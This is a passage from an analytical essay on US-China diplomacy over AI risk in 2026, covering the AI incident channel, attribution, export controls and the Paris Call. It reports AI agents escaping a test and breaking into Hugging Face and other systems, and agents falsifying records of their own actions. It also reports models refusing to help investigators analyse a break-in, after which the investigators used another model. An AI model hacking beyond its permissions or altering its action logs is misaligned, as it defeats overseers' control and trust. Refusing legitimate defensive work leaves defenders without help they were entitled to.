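The incidents could also look like an American problem. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face that type of risk and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up. The bystander in Che and colleagues' model reasons similarly when it treats an attack on its neighbour as a special case.

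But AI failures should be harder to dismiss than a distant invasion. An invader may want only one country's territory, whereas Chinese companies are building the same kind of agents by similar methods. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, lists the Chinese company Tencent among the developers whose agents have hacked their own companies, other businesses or governments. China's own AI safety framework warns that AI development may become self-accelerating, as Thorbecke also reports. Such failures could therefore happen in China too, and the more open question for Beijing is how soon.

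These incidents have not narrowed the range of possible thresholds much. They show that agents can escape from a test and break into other people's computers, but not how close such agents are to causing a catastrophe. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, a vague warning did not reliably change how much players paid. The two governments have resumed talks since Mythos, but Trager still calls their efforts to cooperate on safety weak, because each seems to believe it must outpace the other.

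### Accident or attack?

When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian portal, Australia had little reason to suspect an act of war, because the company was American and the two countries were allies. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, as The Straits Times reports, finds it unclear how the American and Chinese governments could assure each other that an intrusion was not deliberate if AI agents got into sensitive systems in either country.

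The victim would have to consider whether the rival ordered the attack, the rival's AI acted by itself, or criminals were responsible. Chan adds that a third party could disguise its own attack as the rival's. If an AI system interfered with nuclear command networks, leaders might have only minutes to decide, according to the researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

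The two governments agreed in September to set up an emergency line, which would let them talk but might not let them convince each other. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the victim would learn nothing from a denial. The accused government would have to offer something an attacker would probably withhold, such as detailed records of what the AI system did. Suppose the victim considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If nine in ten innocent governments would hand over such records but only one in ten guilty ones would, receiving them should raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 90%.

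The Hugging Face incident suggests that this would be difficult. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for several days, according to *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, so American officials who received a call in the first hours might have had nothing to report. Trager says the agents also found ways to falsify records of their actions. Records that an AI system could have altered are much weaker evidence of innocence.

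AI can also make a government see a threat where there is none. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً* describes an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned of the mistake.

Whether a shared danger brings rivals together depends partly on whether they can tell who caused it. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the Soviet and British governments both knew who had attacked. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California or Shenzhen would have no army or flag to mark it as a separate enemy, so the victim could easily blame the country it came from. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that such an accident could lead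 to retaliation. Without a way to prove what happened, a serious incident could increase distrust between the American and Chinese governments just when they had most reason to cooperate.

### Whose hackers, and whose models?

Chan's common enemy is a non-state actor, but governments may disagree about who counts as one. According to Kurir, the security company CloudSek reported in November 2026 that a hacker group linked to Kazakhstan had used an open-source AI agent to steal more than 2,000 documents from Tajik state bodies. A link to a country doesn't prove that its government ordered the attack. But a government that protects such hackers or benefits from their work may have little interest in helping the victim find them.

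Governments may disagree even more about developers of open-weight models. Someone worried about safety arbitrage would see a company that publishes a powerful model with weak safeguards as helping terrorists, while the Chinese government may see the same company as a national success. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that websites such as Hugging Face should host foreign open-weight models only if the models pass American safety tests. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if the United States uses safety talks to press China over open models, China will see this as a disguised attempt to make it less competitive.

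The Hugging Face incident also shows that weak safeguards can help defenders. Investigators asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help analyse the break-in, but the models refused because the request involved hacking. The investigators then completed the work with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Defenders, too, can practise safety arbitrage by switching to a less guarded model. A developer that maintains strict safeguards alone may therefore lose paying customers, which gives each developer a reason to wait for the others.

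Each government has also treated the other country's models as security risks. Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Xiao also reports that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. These may have been reasonable precautions, but a government that regards the other country's AI companies as dangerous will find it hard to work with that country to decide which companies are careless.

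The two governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on which acts to prohibit, as states did with hijackings and bombings. They could require that no public model help anyone make a pathogen, and they wouldn't have to decide which groups are terrorists or whether open-weight models are good for the world. This is close to Qi's condition that cooperation deal with specific dangers. A similar rule on hacking should be harder to agree on, because governments want that ability for themselves and defenders need it too. Agreement on pathogens should be easier because a pathogen could spread back to the country that released it, although that risk did not stop the Soviet Union from turning smallpox into a weapon.

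## What governments agreed on AI risk in 2026

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI risk and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither had promised to delay or limit its AI development, or to open any of it to inspection.

The United States and China had little earlier cooperation on AI to build on. In May 2024, their officials met in Geneva, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American export restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again on the subject under Joe Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

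### Beijing in May

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May 2026, a month after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a "protocol" for AI, mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. Its spokesman spoke more broadly of cooperating on AI's "development and governance" and did not mention non-state actors in the remarks TAG24 reported.

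Bessent's protocol is the closest either government has come to naming the common enemy that Chan describes. But he doubted the two governments would be talking if China were ahead in AI, and said the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. China could agree that terrorists should not have such models and still object to American rules for preventing it.

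### New York and Washington in September

Bessent hardened his tone before the next meeting, warning in early September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the output of someone else's model. China answered the accusation and still came to the talks, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026).

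On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He described this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty, and Greer said chip export controls were not up for discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," Bessent told reporters (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

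According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent said the next step would be to define shared protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for non-state actors who spread cyber and biological weapons. The protocol he had announced in May was therefore still unwritten four months later.

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman described the New York meeting on 24 September as the first session of the AI dialogue and said it took place under the two countries' arrangement for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The meeting produced the proposal for an incident channel and an agreement to meet again. The men in charge had the authority to make a deal, but their main business was tariffs.

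China accepted the proposal within the week. After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two promises in nearly the same words, but called the technology AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

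ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, since soldiers would probably be the first to respond to an apparent attack.

Huxiu suggests that a leak prompted the agreement. Two days before the New York talks, CNN revealed the faulty AI-assisted report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Neither government has linked the leak to the talks. It may have made them more urgent, but it doesn't explain why they began, because the leaders had already agreed on a dialogue in May.

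### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

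Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that Bessent considered this one of the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military AI or the incident channel.

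| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments on AI |
| **September: the channel** | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| **September: the name** | Both leaders will say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| **November: military use** | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should always stay under human control |
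| **November: regulation** | Both leaders want "moderate regulations" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

The accounts agree on the promise to talk and differ most on military AI, where a promise could constrain what governments do. China has not contradicted Bessent, so Xi may well have said what Bessent reports. But on the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The leaders could evidently put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to, and they did not do so for military AI.

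Bessent also gave two versions of the understanding. One requires a human in "any" military decision, and the other only in launching a "major military operation". Under the second, a general could approve an operation and then let an AI system choose every target. Volny asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, and the American government has not said. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

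The second session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, eight days after the leaders met. Both sides had confirmed the date, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a 21 November report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government is known to have announced any results.

### What the channel leaves open

In September, neither the United States nor China said when their channel for AI incidents would start working, which incidents would justify using it, or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By mid-November, they still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

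The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count as an incident. The American proposal covers threats to national security, but somebody has to decide what counts as one. The country where an incident began can use that power to avoid embarrassment by calling the incident minor, while the victim can use it to demand an explanation of every intrusion and perhaps learn secrets from the answers. Huxiu reports that China insists on equal terms because it doesn't want the United States to control the definition.

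Bessent leads the American side, but as of late September China had not said who would take calls on its side. This matters because Chinese officials have refused calls during a crisis before. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The most detailed Chinese proposals come from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites people close to the Chinese negotiators and calls for China and the United States to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. These rules would be stricter than anything Bessent has described in public. But the account does not speak formally for the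 government, and proposing strict reporting rules does not show that China would report its own accidents.

Suppose a government loses 2 by reporting an accident, because the report reveals a weakness or a secret capability. If it stays silent and its rival discovers the accident, it loses 20, because the rival may take the accident for an attack. The government should report if the chance of discovery is above 10%. It would report an AI agent that had broken into the rival's power grid, but not one that had escaped inside its own laboratory, where the chance of discovery might be 1%. A penalty for silence would hardly help, because it would apply only if the rival found out. At a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to be above 180 to make reporting the better choice.

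The channel is therefore better suited to explaining accidents that the other side can already see than to collecting near misses. Yuyuan Tantian rightly argues that without reports, the two countries can't build up a record of cases or learn how the risks change. But a government has the least reason to report hidden cases, even though both governments could learn the most from them about how close they are to losing control.

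### Chips, models and robots

While the two governments prepared to talk about safety, each restricted what the other could get. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent's department wrote it with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the official in charge of the AI dialogue also helped tighten the chip controls.

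China threatened countermeasures. On 16 October it had already proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It would therefore do little about safety arbitrage, because attackers can most easily get the models that anyone can download.

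On 30 November, China also announced that it would require export licences for some walking and wheeled robots from 29 December. Restrictions on selected AI products are to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

Bessent sees no contradiction between the rivalry and the talks. In the interview about military AI, quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said the United States had to stay ahead because Chinese models were "dangerous" and were behind "any SI-based attack that you see". The claim is wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. It also changes who the enemy is. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but by November he was blaming the attacks on the models of China, his negotiating partner. States have had similar trouble agreeing on a common enemy in terrorism, where they dispute who is a terrorist.

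Trump has been willing to discuss AI rules with Xi but not to accept global ones. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) reported that he rejected worldwide regulation. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. He has not said which regulations he means.

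### Paris and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to include more countries. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

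Some of the companies that build the most powerful models have signed the Paris Call, which gives it one advantage over the channel between Washington and Beijing. A government can't warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of, and OpenAI took several days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. But without the two leading governments, nobody can require the remaining companies to join, and the companies that have signed can decide for themselves when outside testing is appropriate.

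The UN's work on AI formally includes both powers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on governing AI, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

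A panel like this could help where governments distrust each other's warnings, just as the report from nonpartisan experts helped between the American parties in Myrick's experiment. But an assessment can't settle much between two governments if one rejects the body that wrote it.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That is very short by UN standards, as governments have been negotiating the draft terrorism convention since 2000. Trump had also rejected global rules on AI four days before Guterres's call.

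### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of the talks argue that rivals have to start with something easy. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks summits are valuable when they build enough capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

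Cold War history is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But the hotline was not the reason for the test ban. The two countries had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and they could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Governments cannot yet detect a dangerous AI training run in the same way.

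Critics can reply that the talks let both leaders look responsible without giving anything up. The talks may also last only as long as the American lead in AI. Bessent said in May that they depended on it, and Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in it gave him more room to approve them. But the lead may be small. Huxiu cites a Stanford report in which the best American model scored 1,503 in a ranking based on users' preferences and the best Chinese one 1,464, so users would prefer the American model only about 55% of the time. Users' preferences may understate the American lead on harder tasks. Still, if China catches up, the United States may lose interest in talking when it has the most to gain from Chinese restraint.

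A stronger agreement was hardly within reach in 2026, though, so it is difficult to call the talks a substitute for one. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Leaving chips out of the talks does not prove bad faith either. In May, Sun recommended keeping chip exports separate to improve the atmosphere, and the superpowers kept building nuclear weapons while they worked together against proliferation. The talks would do harm if they persuaded the public, or the leaders themselves, that somebody was already dealing with the danger.

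So far, the two governments have agreed to communicate but not to slow down. This fits all three views of shared threats to some extent. A warning line is useful to each country as long as the other answers it, so neither has much reason to free-ride. Slowing down would be a sacrifice, and nobody knows how much of it would be enough. The record can't show whether distrust or the wish to keep a lead is the larger obstacle, because a government with either motive would have signed the same agreements. Trump's own explanation points to the wish to keep a lead. He talks about winning and about the value that regulation could destroy, and if those are his real reasons, proof that China was holding back would not be enough to change his mind.

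The leaders have another chance to go further at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI regulation is on the agenda for their meeting, along with trade and Taiwan, but *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* mentions only tariffs as a possible result. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, so it could stall if those talks break down, even if both governments remain as worried about AI.
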